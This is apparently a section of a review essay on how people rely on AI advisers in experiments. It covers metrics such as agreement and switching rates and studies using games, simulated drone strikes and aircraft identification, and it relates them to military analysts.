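Choosing which of a real model's answers to show people can also change the task. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, identified the real person in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then assembled sets of five transcripts in which GPT-4 was right once, twice or three times, to create a poor, a middling and a good adviser.

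But the transcripts that GPT-4 misjudged were apparently hard for people too. Participants working alone did worse than chance on the poor adviser's set and much better on the other two, so comparing the advisers also means comparing hard transcripts with easier ones. It is fairer to compare people who were told the adviser's accuracy with people who saw the same set but were not told. Those who didn't know that the adviser was poor followed it and became less accurate than they had been alone, whereas those who knew did not. Using a newer model would change little in this design, because the researchers chose how often the adviser was right, but people may expect more of an AI now than they did in 2024.

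In some simulated strikes, participants receive random advice. This makes it easy to show people shifting towards worthless advice, but participants who think a capable AI produced it have a reason to follow it.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Most present-day experiments on AI advice use a *two-stage design*, which is the judge-advisor procedure with an AI as the adviser. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI was persuaded or already thought the same. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their 2026 review used such a design, and four used a *concurrent* design, in which people see the task and the advice together. (Some studies used both.)

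Real work often looks more like the concurrent design. A Maven user sees a vehicle and the yellow box around it at the same time, and nobody first asks for an unaided opinion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may cling to a first answer because they have already given it, which would make them look more averse to the advice than they otherwise would. The two-stage design also makes automation bias harder to see, because an analyst who would normally read the label and skip the video has to watch the video to give a first answer.

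One alternative is to include a comparison group with no adviser, as in the cockpit experiment. This shows the average effect of the advice but not which people it persuaded. Another is to record whether people check the advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who asked a chatbot questions, records the number of web pages participants visited before answering, their accuracy, and their agreement with the chatbot.

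### What participants earn and learn

Skitka's students took part for course credit. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision. Participants therefore lost the same amount whether they called a fake review genuine or a genuine one fake, which puts the cost threshold at 50%. To reproduce the decision facing an analyst who thinks a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, an experimenter would have to deduct nine times as much for a false alarm as for a miss.

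Which answers earn money also matters. Vodrahalli and colleagues based participants' bonus on their answers before and after the AI's advice. If only the final answer earned money, participants could save effort by guessing at first and thinking later, and some of their changes of mind would look like reliance on the AI.

Many experimenters withhold feedback. Schemmer and colleagues gave it only for two practice reviews, and Vodrahalli and colleagues gave none on individual questions. Withholding feedback keeps early and late decisions comparable and resembles intelligence work, where outcomes often stay unknown. However, participants then have little chance to learn how good the adviser is, so the experiment largely measures what they expected of AI when they arrived. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants about those expectations and concluded that people followed the weaker advisers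 because they overestimated them. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how people's reliance changes over time, though an analyst might use the same agent for years.

### Scoring the decisions

The weight of advice suits numerical answers. For choices such as "hostile" or "harmless", researchers count how often people agree with the AI or change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual scores, including two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues:

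- Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's / all decisions
- Switching rate = switches to the AI's answer / all initial disagreements
- Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice
- Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice
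- Team accuracy = correct final answers / all decisions

Suppose three analysts each label 100 convoys with the agent's help, with the same accuracy and independent errors as in the earlier example. Before any switching, the agent and the analyst are both right about 56 convoys, only the agent is right about 24, only the analyst is right about 14, and neither is right about 6. No analyst changes an answer that the agent agrees with. When they disagree with the agent, Analyst A has some ability to tell when it is wrong, B switches to its answer in a random half of cases, and C always switches.

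| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice, of 24 | 17 | 12 | 24 |
| Switches to wrong advice, of 14 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Switching rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 71% | 50% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 86% | 50% | 0% |
| Team accuracy | 85% | 75% | 80% |

A and B have the same agreement rate and the same switching rate, but A labels ten more convoys correctly. Both agreement rates are high mainly because A and B each gave the same label as the agent to 62 convoys from the start. Accuracy can also mislead, because C is more accurate than B but has added nothing to the agent's work, and would follow the agent just as readily on a day when the agent was usually wrong.

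Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much the accuracy of people's decisions can vary when they follow an AI at the same rate. If an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, the person may get anywhere from 40% to 100% of decisions right. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should expect to get 58% right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They also show that for yes-or-no decisions, a person can beat the AI only by following it at a rate above twice its accuracy minus 100%. If an agent is right 80% of the time, for example, an analyst who follows fewer than 60% of its labels will do worse than the agent alone, however well they choose which ones to reject.

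The two ratios also need to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw no explanations switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). This means they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI said. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, participants switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. That suggests some ability to tell correct advice from wrong, though the rise from 30% to 39% was only borderline significant, and neither the group with explanations nor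 the group without them ended up significantly more accurate than it had been alone.

Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in an older experiment with hotel reviews, which had measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's advice. People shown highlighted words and people told the AI's accuracy had similar losses from following the advice too often or too rarely, but those told the accuracy lost less from following it in the wrong cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations added two to four percentage points to a score that combined following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Participants overrode about as much of the wrong advice with explanations (38%) as without (40%), so the higher score doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors.

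Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies counted every final answer that followed wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake alone. Ten others used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Analyst A's overreliance rate is 40% (8 of the agent's 20 wrong labels) under the first definition and 14% (2 of 14) under the second. Comparing rates from two experiments therefore requires knowing which definition each one used.

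### Why asking about trust is not enough

Many researchers ask people how much they trust an AI, which is much easier than measuring whether they act on its advice. Schemmer and colleagues' participants rated their trust at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, yet those who saw explanations switched to correct advice more often. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in their behavior.

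Students in Skitka's study thought on average that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they obeyed most of its wrong instructions. People may follow a machine they distrust because checking takes too long, or overrule one they trust because they are confident in their own judgment. Questionnaires can still help explain a choice that researchers have observed.

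### Which task to use

The table compares the main kinds of stand-in task. Individual experiments vary, particularly in what they pay and how long they take.

| Task | Ground truth | Expertise needed | Usual stakes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy games | The result, or a strong program's rating of each move | The rules, though skill varies widely | Points or a small bonus | Seconds to minutes per move |
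| Rapid identification of vehicles, ships or aircraft | The experimenter fixes it | Little, after brief training | A small payment and imaginary deaths | Seconds |
| Forecasting | The event, often weeks or months later | General knowledge and practice with probabilities | Prizes or a public score | Minutes to days |
| Lie detection | A record of who lied | None, and most people do little better than chance | A small payment | Minutes |
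| Mock professional projects | Seldom a single answer, so experts grade the work | Professional training | Reputation or a grade | Hours to weeks |

A task that is easy to score usually leaves out something that makes the real decision hard. Rapid identification reproduces the time pressure on the analyst watching the convoy, but the experimenter has already decided which vehicles are hostile. A mock assessment is closer to an analyst's normal work, but if graders disagree about its quality, researchers can't be certain whether the AI's advice improved it. Forecasting is one of the few tasks that analysts also do in their real work and that can eventually be scored against actual events, although a forecaster doesn't have to order a strike.

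Lie-detection tasks resemble intelligence work in that both involve deceptive sources, but they are better for studying how people respond to an AI's reputation than how experts catch its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues' participants, judging hotel reviews alone, were right about only 55% of them, when guessing would have given 50%. People with so little evidence of their own have hardly any grounds for overruling an adviser.

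### What the field has mostly studied

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. The average study had about 309 participants. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a working one. The tasks included classifying birds, planning trips, approving loans, solving mazes and predicting whether offenders would reoffend, but none came from intelligence analysis or military command.

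Because the review left out studies that measured only trust or agreement, it covers the studies with the most careful measurement. Even among these, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so researchers have looked harder for overreliance.

Laboratories usually rely on lay people, but some experiments test professionals. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated their experiment with dermatologists, who had to decide whether to biopsy a skin lesion, and got results similar to those from more than 1,100 crowd workers. But research on advice has long kept controlled studies separate from realistic ones. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found two distinct bodies of work, laboratory experiments and observations inside organisations.

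The scores suit some kinds of AI better than others. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly used them for tasks with a fixed answer, where a person either accepts or rejects the AI's choice. An analyst who receives an assessment drafted by an AI may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete a third, and neither the switching rate nor Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios can measure that kind of partial acceptance.

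## What do strategy games with an AI adviser show?

Games avoid the problem of partial acceptance because the advice is usually a single move, which the player either makes or doesn't. Researchers can score each move separately, even in a game the player loses. In Connect Four, a computer can work out who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly. Nobody has done this for chess, but the best programs play so much better than any human that researchers use their ratings of moves as the ground truth. An experimenter can set the adviser's skill by choosing how long to train its neural network, instead of scripting its mistakes. A player can see dozens of recommendations and their consequences within an hour.

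### Connect Four with weak and strong agents

In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?* (Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis, 2024), people played ten games of Connect Four with advice from an AI agent. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The agents were neural networks with low, medium or high amounts of training. Their advice was either *categorical*, naming a move, or *probabilistic*, giving probabilities such as 70% for one column and 20% for another. Each participant experienced only one of the six combinations of training level and advice format (a 2 × 3 between-subjects design). On every turn, participants proposed a move, saw the agent's recommendation and then made their move.

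In a hypothetical game, the opponent has discs side by side in the third and fourth columns of the bottom row, with empty places on both sides. The participant wants to start their own line and proposes the seventh column. This would lose the game, because the opponent could add a third disc beside the first two and then complete the line at either end, and the participant could block only one end. The agent recommends the fifth column, which prevents this, and the participant plays there.

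As in other two-stage experiments, the researchers can record that the participant switched from a blunder to good advice. Over ten games, the proposals also help distinguish learning from copying. If the same trap comes up in the sixth game and the participant proposes a block before seeing any advice, they have probably learned something. If their proposals stay poor while their final moves are good, they are only copying the agent.

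Participants with the highly trained agent improved at first but soon plateaued because, according to Dunning and colleagues, they relied on it uncritically. Participants relied too little on the less skilled agents. The format of the advice affected neither participants' skill nor their choices.

Copying the best agent may be sensible, since a weaker player who can't tell when the agent is wrong does best by always following it. But someone who only copies won't be ready to play without the agent, which matters if the aim is to become a better player rather than to win these ten games. Dunning and colleagues conclude that an agent's value depends partly on whether people can learn from its advice.

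Neglecting the weaker agents more clearly hurt participants. An agent that finds a good move on 60% of its turns is a poor player, but it is still better than a participant who finds one on 50%. Participants may have seen such an agent make a few obvious blunders and then discounted the rest of its advice.

It is less surprising that probabilities didn't help, because they usually measure how strongly the network prefers a move, and a badly trained network can strongly prefer a bad one. Dunning and colleagues recommend their method to organisations that want to compare designs for a decision aid, and it can test choices such as whether to show probabilities.

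### The Army's prisoner's dilemma

An earlier experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, seemed to find that people ignored even excellent advice, though the full paper supports a more modest conclusion. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) quotes James Schaffer, who led the experiment, as saying that "two-thirds of human decisions disagreed with the AI" however many errors the AI made.

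Schaffer, O’Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, analysed 529 people who played a repeated *prisoner's dilemma* online. In such a game, each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does worse if all of them do it. Here, three diners repeatedly ate out and split the bill equally, and each could order a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. The participant's points in each round depended on what everyone ordered:

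| | Participant orders hotdog | Participant orders lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Both others order hotdogs | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| One other orders a hotdog | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| Neither orders a hotdog | 8.57 | 13.33 |

Ordering lobster always earns more than ordering a hotdog in a single round. But the other two diners were programs that tended to copy the participant's last order, so ordering a hotdog in one round could lead both programs to order hotdogs in the next. Each program sometimes answered a hotdog with a lobster, or a lobster with a hotdog, and the participant had to work out how often. For example, if the programs never answer a lobster with a hotdog, someone who always orders lobster earns 13.33 points a round. Always ordering hotdogs earns more than that only if each program answers a hotdog with a hotdog more than about 52% of the time.

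The AI adviser, called the Dining Guru, estimated these rates from earlier rounds and recommended the dish that would earn more in the long run. To make its advice worse, the researchers randomly shifted its estimates by up to 25 or 50 percentage points. The adviser might then estimate a true rate of 65% as 40% in one round and 90% in the next, which could change its recommendation. Participants played three games of 55 to 60 rounds each. The table shows how often the adviser and the participants chose the better dish.

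| | Adviser, no added error | Adviser, shifts of up to 25 points | Adviser, shifts of up to 50 points | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 (lobster best) | 92% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| Game 2 (hotdog best) | 65% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
| Game 3 (lobster best) | 79% | 69% | 60% | 62% |
| All games | 78% | 68% | 60% | 59% |

On average, participants followed the adviser in 33% of rounds. They had to move the mouse over the Dining Guru to see its recommendation, and rounds in which they didn't were probably counted as not following it. With only two dishes, someone who never looked at the advice would still choose the recommended dish about half the time, so participants can't have chosen the other dish in all of the remaining 67%. If rounds without a look were counted this way, the figure mostly measures how seldom participants looked at the advice and is weak evidence of how often they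 rejected it.

The Army compared the adviser to a GPS that a driver has to switch on, and a busy officer might also leave a decision aid unopened. But only some of the participants lost much by ignoring the adviser. Those who had the version without added error could have made many more good choices by following it, but the researchers had told them only that its decisions might not be the best ones. The worst version did barely better than the participants overall, and worse than they did in two of the three games.

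Schaffer's remark that errors made no difference was true when the adviser gathered its information automatically, which mostly hid its errors. But participants who had to enter their own estimates of how the other diners behaved followed the advice less when it contained more errors, probably because they could see that it didn't fit what they had entered.

People who said they were familiar with such games followed the adviser less but reported trusting it more. They also did worse on a test of the rules and made slightly fewer good choices. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these participants thought the adviser was good but considered themselves better. They also consider a simpler explanation, that people claimed to trust the adviser because they knew researchers were evaluating them. This is plausible because the questionnaire measured both familiarity and trust by asking people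 how far they agreed with favourable statements, so anyone inclined to agree with everything would have scored high on both. When the adviser showed the expected points behind its recommendation, the least familiar quarter of participants followed it in about 40% of rounds instead of 30%, but the others did not follow it significantly more often.

### Advice that pays off later

A player can reject good advice because its benefit takes time to appear. Researchers can study this with a *bandit task*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, in which people choose repeatedly among options whose average payoffs they don't know. They must decide when to *exploit* the best option so far and when to *explore* others that might be better.

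Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, gave people ten boxes to choose from. An algorithm kept an estimate of each box's average payoff and of how uncertain that estimate was. In outline, it recommended the box with the highest value of

estimated payoff + exploration weight × uncertainty.

One box might have an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, and another an estimate of 55 and an uncertainty of 10. An algorithm that multiplies the uncertainty by a weight of 0.2 and adds it to the estimate chooses the familiar box (60.4 against 57). With a weight of 1, it chooses the uncertain one (65 against 62). Both can be sensible, because the second algorithm gives up a few points now for information that may earn more later.

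The analysis covered 587 people, who first did three tasks alone. They then did three more, either without advice or with an algorithm that favoured exploring, favoured exploiting or fell in between. They were paid £2.50 plus a points-based bonus that averaged £4.14. All three algorithms improved people's choices, but participants were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did. They were no more willing to follow one whose recommendations resembled their own choices.

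Bao and colleagues suggest that people saw consistent recommendations as a sign of expertise. They also raise the possibility that exploratory advice leads to more variable payoffs. A person who opens an uncertain box on the algorithm's advice will often be disappointed, even if opening it was the right decision. People can therefore learn from immediate feedback to ignore good advice. Researchers also find it hard to tell how many recommendations a participant wrongly rejected, because nobody can calculate the best choice in most bandit tasks. They have to compare total earnings instead.

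### Naming the move or flagging the moment

In chess, a move can also affect a player's decisions much later in the game. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues used this feature of chess in a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, to compare two kinds of help. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI gave what the researchers call an *action signal*, revealing the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an *attention signal*, telling players that the moment was important without recommending a move. Participants also played some games without help.

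Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but players then made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer to decide. Attention signals improved both the immediate move and the following ones. For expert players, attention signals provided more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from them, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help someone who can't find it.

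Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect. They think players who received the answer put in less effort and lost their train of thought. The name suggests another explanation, that the best move led to a position the player would not have reached alone and didn't understand.

Newer research supports this second explanation. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a chess program chooses its best move by assuming perfect play afterwards. They trained models on large numbers of online games to predict how players of a given skill would continue from each position. Suppose a win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a player can expect 0.55 points without help. The program's best move might raise this only to 0.60, because the player will mishandle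 the complicated position that follows. A simpler move might raise it to 0.70, although it would be worse for a perfect player. If the AI can intervene only once, it should choose the simpler move.

In simulations, moves chosen this way generally did better than those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, they significantly improved the results of low- and medium-skill players, and helped strong players about as much as Stockfish's moves did. The AI made these moves for the players, so the experiment did not test whether people would have accepted them as advice. But the results matter for scoring such advice, because researchers who treat a program's best move as the correct answer may record underreliance when a player sensibly rejects a move that the player wouldn't know how to follow up.

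An attention signal, which alerts the player to a position that deserves extra thought, is also limited by how reliably the system can identify such positions. A chess program can do this reliably by comparing the best move with the alternatives, but an agent that monitors a road has no equally dependable way to tell which convoy deserves a closer look.

The form of the advice also mattered in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances by private message and try to capture territories called supply centres. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users’ Strategy* (2024) reports that players who received advice on both moves and messages scored more points than those who received advice on moves alone. Advice on messages alone made no difference or may have hurt. Beginners received both kinds of advice in five cases, and in four of those they finished with more supply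 centres than they started with. These comparisons are tentative because the study covered only a dozen games. It also found that reading advice could help players who didn't follow it, so counting accepted moves would miss this benefit.

### Two advisers and a delayed result

A commander may receive recommendations from several agents and learn only later how the whole operation went. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval game to study this. The player has five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI agent recommends how many to use for defence, and another recommends how many to use for the attack. Each agent sees only its own part of the battle. The player decides once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each decision. The player can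 see a running score but can't tell from it which decision caused a loss, because earlier decisions affect later ones.

The analysis covered 26 people who played six games each. The defence agent tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored higher when they sent them later and more gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less to their scores. After a bad game, players would therefore have gained most by overruling the defence agent. Instead, those who had attacked early often kept their approach to defence and delayed their next attack. They were much less likely to do this after a good game (p = 0.002). Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but the difference between small losses and small wins was not significant.

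Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong agent. They infer this from which decisions players changed, and that doesn't directly show whom players blamed. They acknowledge that players may have thought they lost because their defence was too thin, and delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. That would be a mistake about tactics and needn't involve a judgment about either agent.

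The order of the games is another problem. Players tended to lose the hard games and win the easy ones, and every hard game except the last came before an easier one. After a loss, players therefore often faced a weaker enemy, which could itself have been a reason to change tactics. The researchers also used poorly trained agents in the easy games and fully trained ones in the others, so players tended to get their best scores with the worst advisers. Anyone who judged the agents by results would have misjudged their quality, even without any bias in assigning blame.

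### Why the games give different results

The results from Connect Four and the dining game differ partly because players received the advice in different ways. Dunning and colleagues showed it to everyone on every turn, whereas Schaffer and colleagues' participants had to look for it. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because people can neglect an adviser they have to consult and still copy one whose answer is already on the screen.

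Players' familiarity with a game affects how much they need advice and what they can do with it. Chess experts could use a warning alone because they knew how to search for the move. In the dining game, people who said they knew such games consulted the adviser less, even though they understood the rules less well. Players' expectations of the adviser also differ between games. Chess players already know that programs are stronger than they are, and Poulidis and colleagues chose chess partly because players trust AI recommendations there. Participants in the dining game had never heard of its adviser, the Dining Guru, so they had to decide for themselves whether it was worth consulting.

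How people respond to an adviser also depends on whether they can see how skilled it is. A bad recommendation in Connect Four can lose the game within a few turns, which gives players a reason to be wary of a weak agent. The automatic Dining Guru's mistakes were hard to notice, and people followed the bad version about as often as the good one. An agent that labels convoys is more like the Dining Guru, since an analyst may not find out which labels were wrong. People may therefore be less cautious with a weak convoy-labelling agent than they were with weak agents in Connect Four.

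## What do simulated targeting decisions show?

Simulated targeting tasks are closer to the convoy decision than board games are, because participants have to decide whether a target is hostile and sometimes whether to kill the people there. The best-known results seem to contradict each other, partly because the researchers calculated their percentages from different sets of trials. In one study, people reversed about two-thirds of their identifications when an AI adviser disagreed with them. In another, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong AI advice in only 3.9% of trials. The rest of the difference probably depends more on what participants could see than on how much they trusted AI.

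### Drone strikes with a random adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The drone visited 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with no pause in between. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. They could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, but nothing in it showed which symbol was right.

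The researchers told participants that some destinations held violent enemies, such as members of the Islamic State, and others held civilians. Refusing to fire was also risky, because surviving enemies would go on to harm civilians. To make the threat vivid, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as seriously as possible. If a participant fired, an animation showed the site exploding.

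The adviser was a robot that introduced itself as a partner. It said it could process images of this kind but might make mistakes, and that the final decision was the participant's. It couldn't actually process images. It agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer. In the practice trial, it agreed with everyone.

Participants first identified the target and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its opinion, and participants identified the target and rated their confidence again. Before they decided whether to fire, the robot made another comment, such as thanking them for changing their minds. During the task, they never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

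Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 students, who met a life-sized humanoid robot either in the room or projected on a wall. They then repeated it with 423 people online.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
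| Fired or withdrew against their first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's advice was right half the time overall, but less often when it disagreed with a student's first answer. Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct one. Students' first answers were right about 72% of the time, so the robot was wrong in roughly 72% of disagreements.

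The accuracy of the students' final choices fell to about 50% in the trials where the robot disagreed with them. UC Merced's announcement of the results, *Study* (2024), reports this figure without limiting it to those trials. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer, so the students' accuracy over all 12 trials would have been about 63%.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the robot?

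Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. Participants lost accuracy by listening to the robot, but whether they should have known better depends on what they could reasonably believe about it. Suppose a participant who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the participant should estimate a 61% chance that the robot is right (0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224, against 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the participant should switch to the robot's answer.

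On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who thought the robot was more capable than themselves were more likely to reverse their decisions.

The robot disagreed with participants in six of 12 trials, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out from this that it was faulty. The disagreements were only weak evidence, because an 80% accurate robot would disagree with a 72% accurate student in about 37% of trials, and would do so six or more times out of 12 in about a quarter of cases. Participants had a stronger reason for doubt in that the robot had said it was fallible and they had no record of its performance. By the strict definition of overreliance, which depends on the evidence people had, the experiment doesn't settle whether participants relied on the robot too much.

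The simulated targeting decisions show how easily people can mistake worthless advice for a second opinion. Participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement carried no information. A commander who heard that an analyst and an AI agent had independently reached the same conclusion could be falsely reassured in the same way.

However, participants didn't follow the robot blindly. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who reversed. People were also more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, so their uncertainty gave them some protection.

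In both experiments, people were less likely to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. The pattern would also make sense if participants considered a false strike worse than a missed one, because they would then need stronger evidence before firing. The researchers had tried to make both mistakes equally serious by telling participants that surviving enemies would harm civilians, but participants may not have seen them as equal.

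Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble real military procedures and wasn't especially stressful. Judging by participants' answers afterwards, its vivid introduction apparently made them take it seriously, though the online experiment excluded anyone who said they hadn't. Every participant saw the same introduction, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of killing civilians made people more or less willing to follow the robot.

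### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a less dramatic task with far more people. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

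Participants then identified ten more aircraft and had either ten or seven seconds for each. The first five were easier, with features only partly hidden. In the last five, a feature could be completely hidden. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training. In each round, they randomly chose the type of adviser, the description, and whether the advice was right or wrong. An adviser described as well tested was therefore wrong as often as one described as still in training.

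Participants changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice, including the many rounds in which the advice matched their first answer. Advice that is right half the time, at random, will contradict a person's answer in about half of all rounds, however accurate the person is. So if participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. That is still below the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, but much closer than 23%.

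People changed their answers more often when the researchers said the adviser was well tested. They were most likely to follow a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed an AI more readily than a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning. The description of the AI's testing made a substantial difference only to people with above-average trust in AI.

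Skill also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed theirs in 18% of rounds, compared with more than 25% among those who got none right. That is sensible, because the less skilled had more to gain from advice.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about how much they had heard about AI and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. In the study's best-known finding, people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The estimate rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. These estimates hold characteristics such as age and education constant.

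Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to overestimate both it and their own understanding, and people who knew a lot to recognise its limits. They compare this to the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people with little skill or knowledge overestimate how much they have.

The curve doesn't separate overreliance from justified reliance, because it counts changes of mind after correct and wrong advice in the same way. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more of the wrong advice, or that they became more stubborn and rejected good and bad advice alike. A further analysis supports the first explanation for people who had done poorly in practice. As AI background increased in this group, the share of advice-driven changes that produced a correct answer rose from about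 50% to nearly 70%. The analysis didn't show a similar improvement for everyone.

Relatively few people were on the falling part of the curve. The average AI background score was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to where reliance peaked, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions completely correctly. Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to learn about AI, so people with more knowledge of it may have differed in other ways that affected their decisions. A course that moved officers from the middle of the scale to the top wouldn't necessarily make them follow AI less often.

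Horowitz and Kahn thought members of the public were suitable participants because relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to behave differently from the public. They could check this assumption in a later experiment with cadets.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited all 529 West Point cadets in a compulsory international relations course to do the same aircraft task, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Of these, 236 completed it. For comparison, the researchers selected 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

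The researchers measured reliance on wrong AI advice using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
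| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those totals include rounds in which the advice was correct. The estimates from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice are 8.3% and 18.2%, about twice as high, because roughly half of the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

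Even 8.3% probably understates how often a wrong recommendation changed the mind of a cadet who had first identified the aircraft correctly. A cadet who had already misidentified it would have had no reason to switch, because the wrong advice would have matched that answer.

### Did the cadets reject correct advice?

Kahn and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for cases where a person did not switch after receiving correct advice. This happened far more often than switching to wrong advice, so they conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. They also conclude that whatever made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to follow correct advice.

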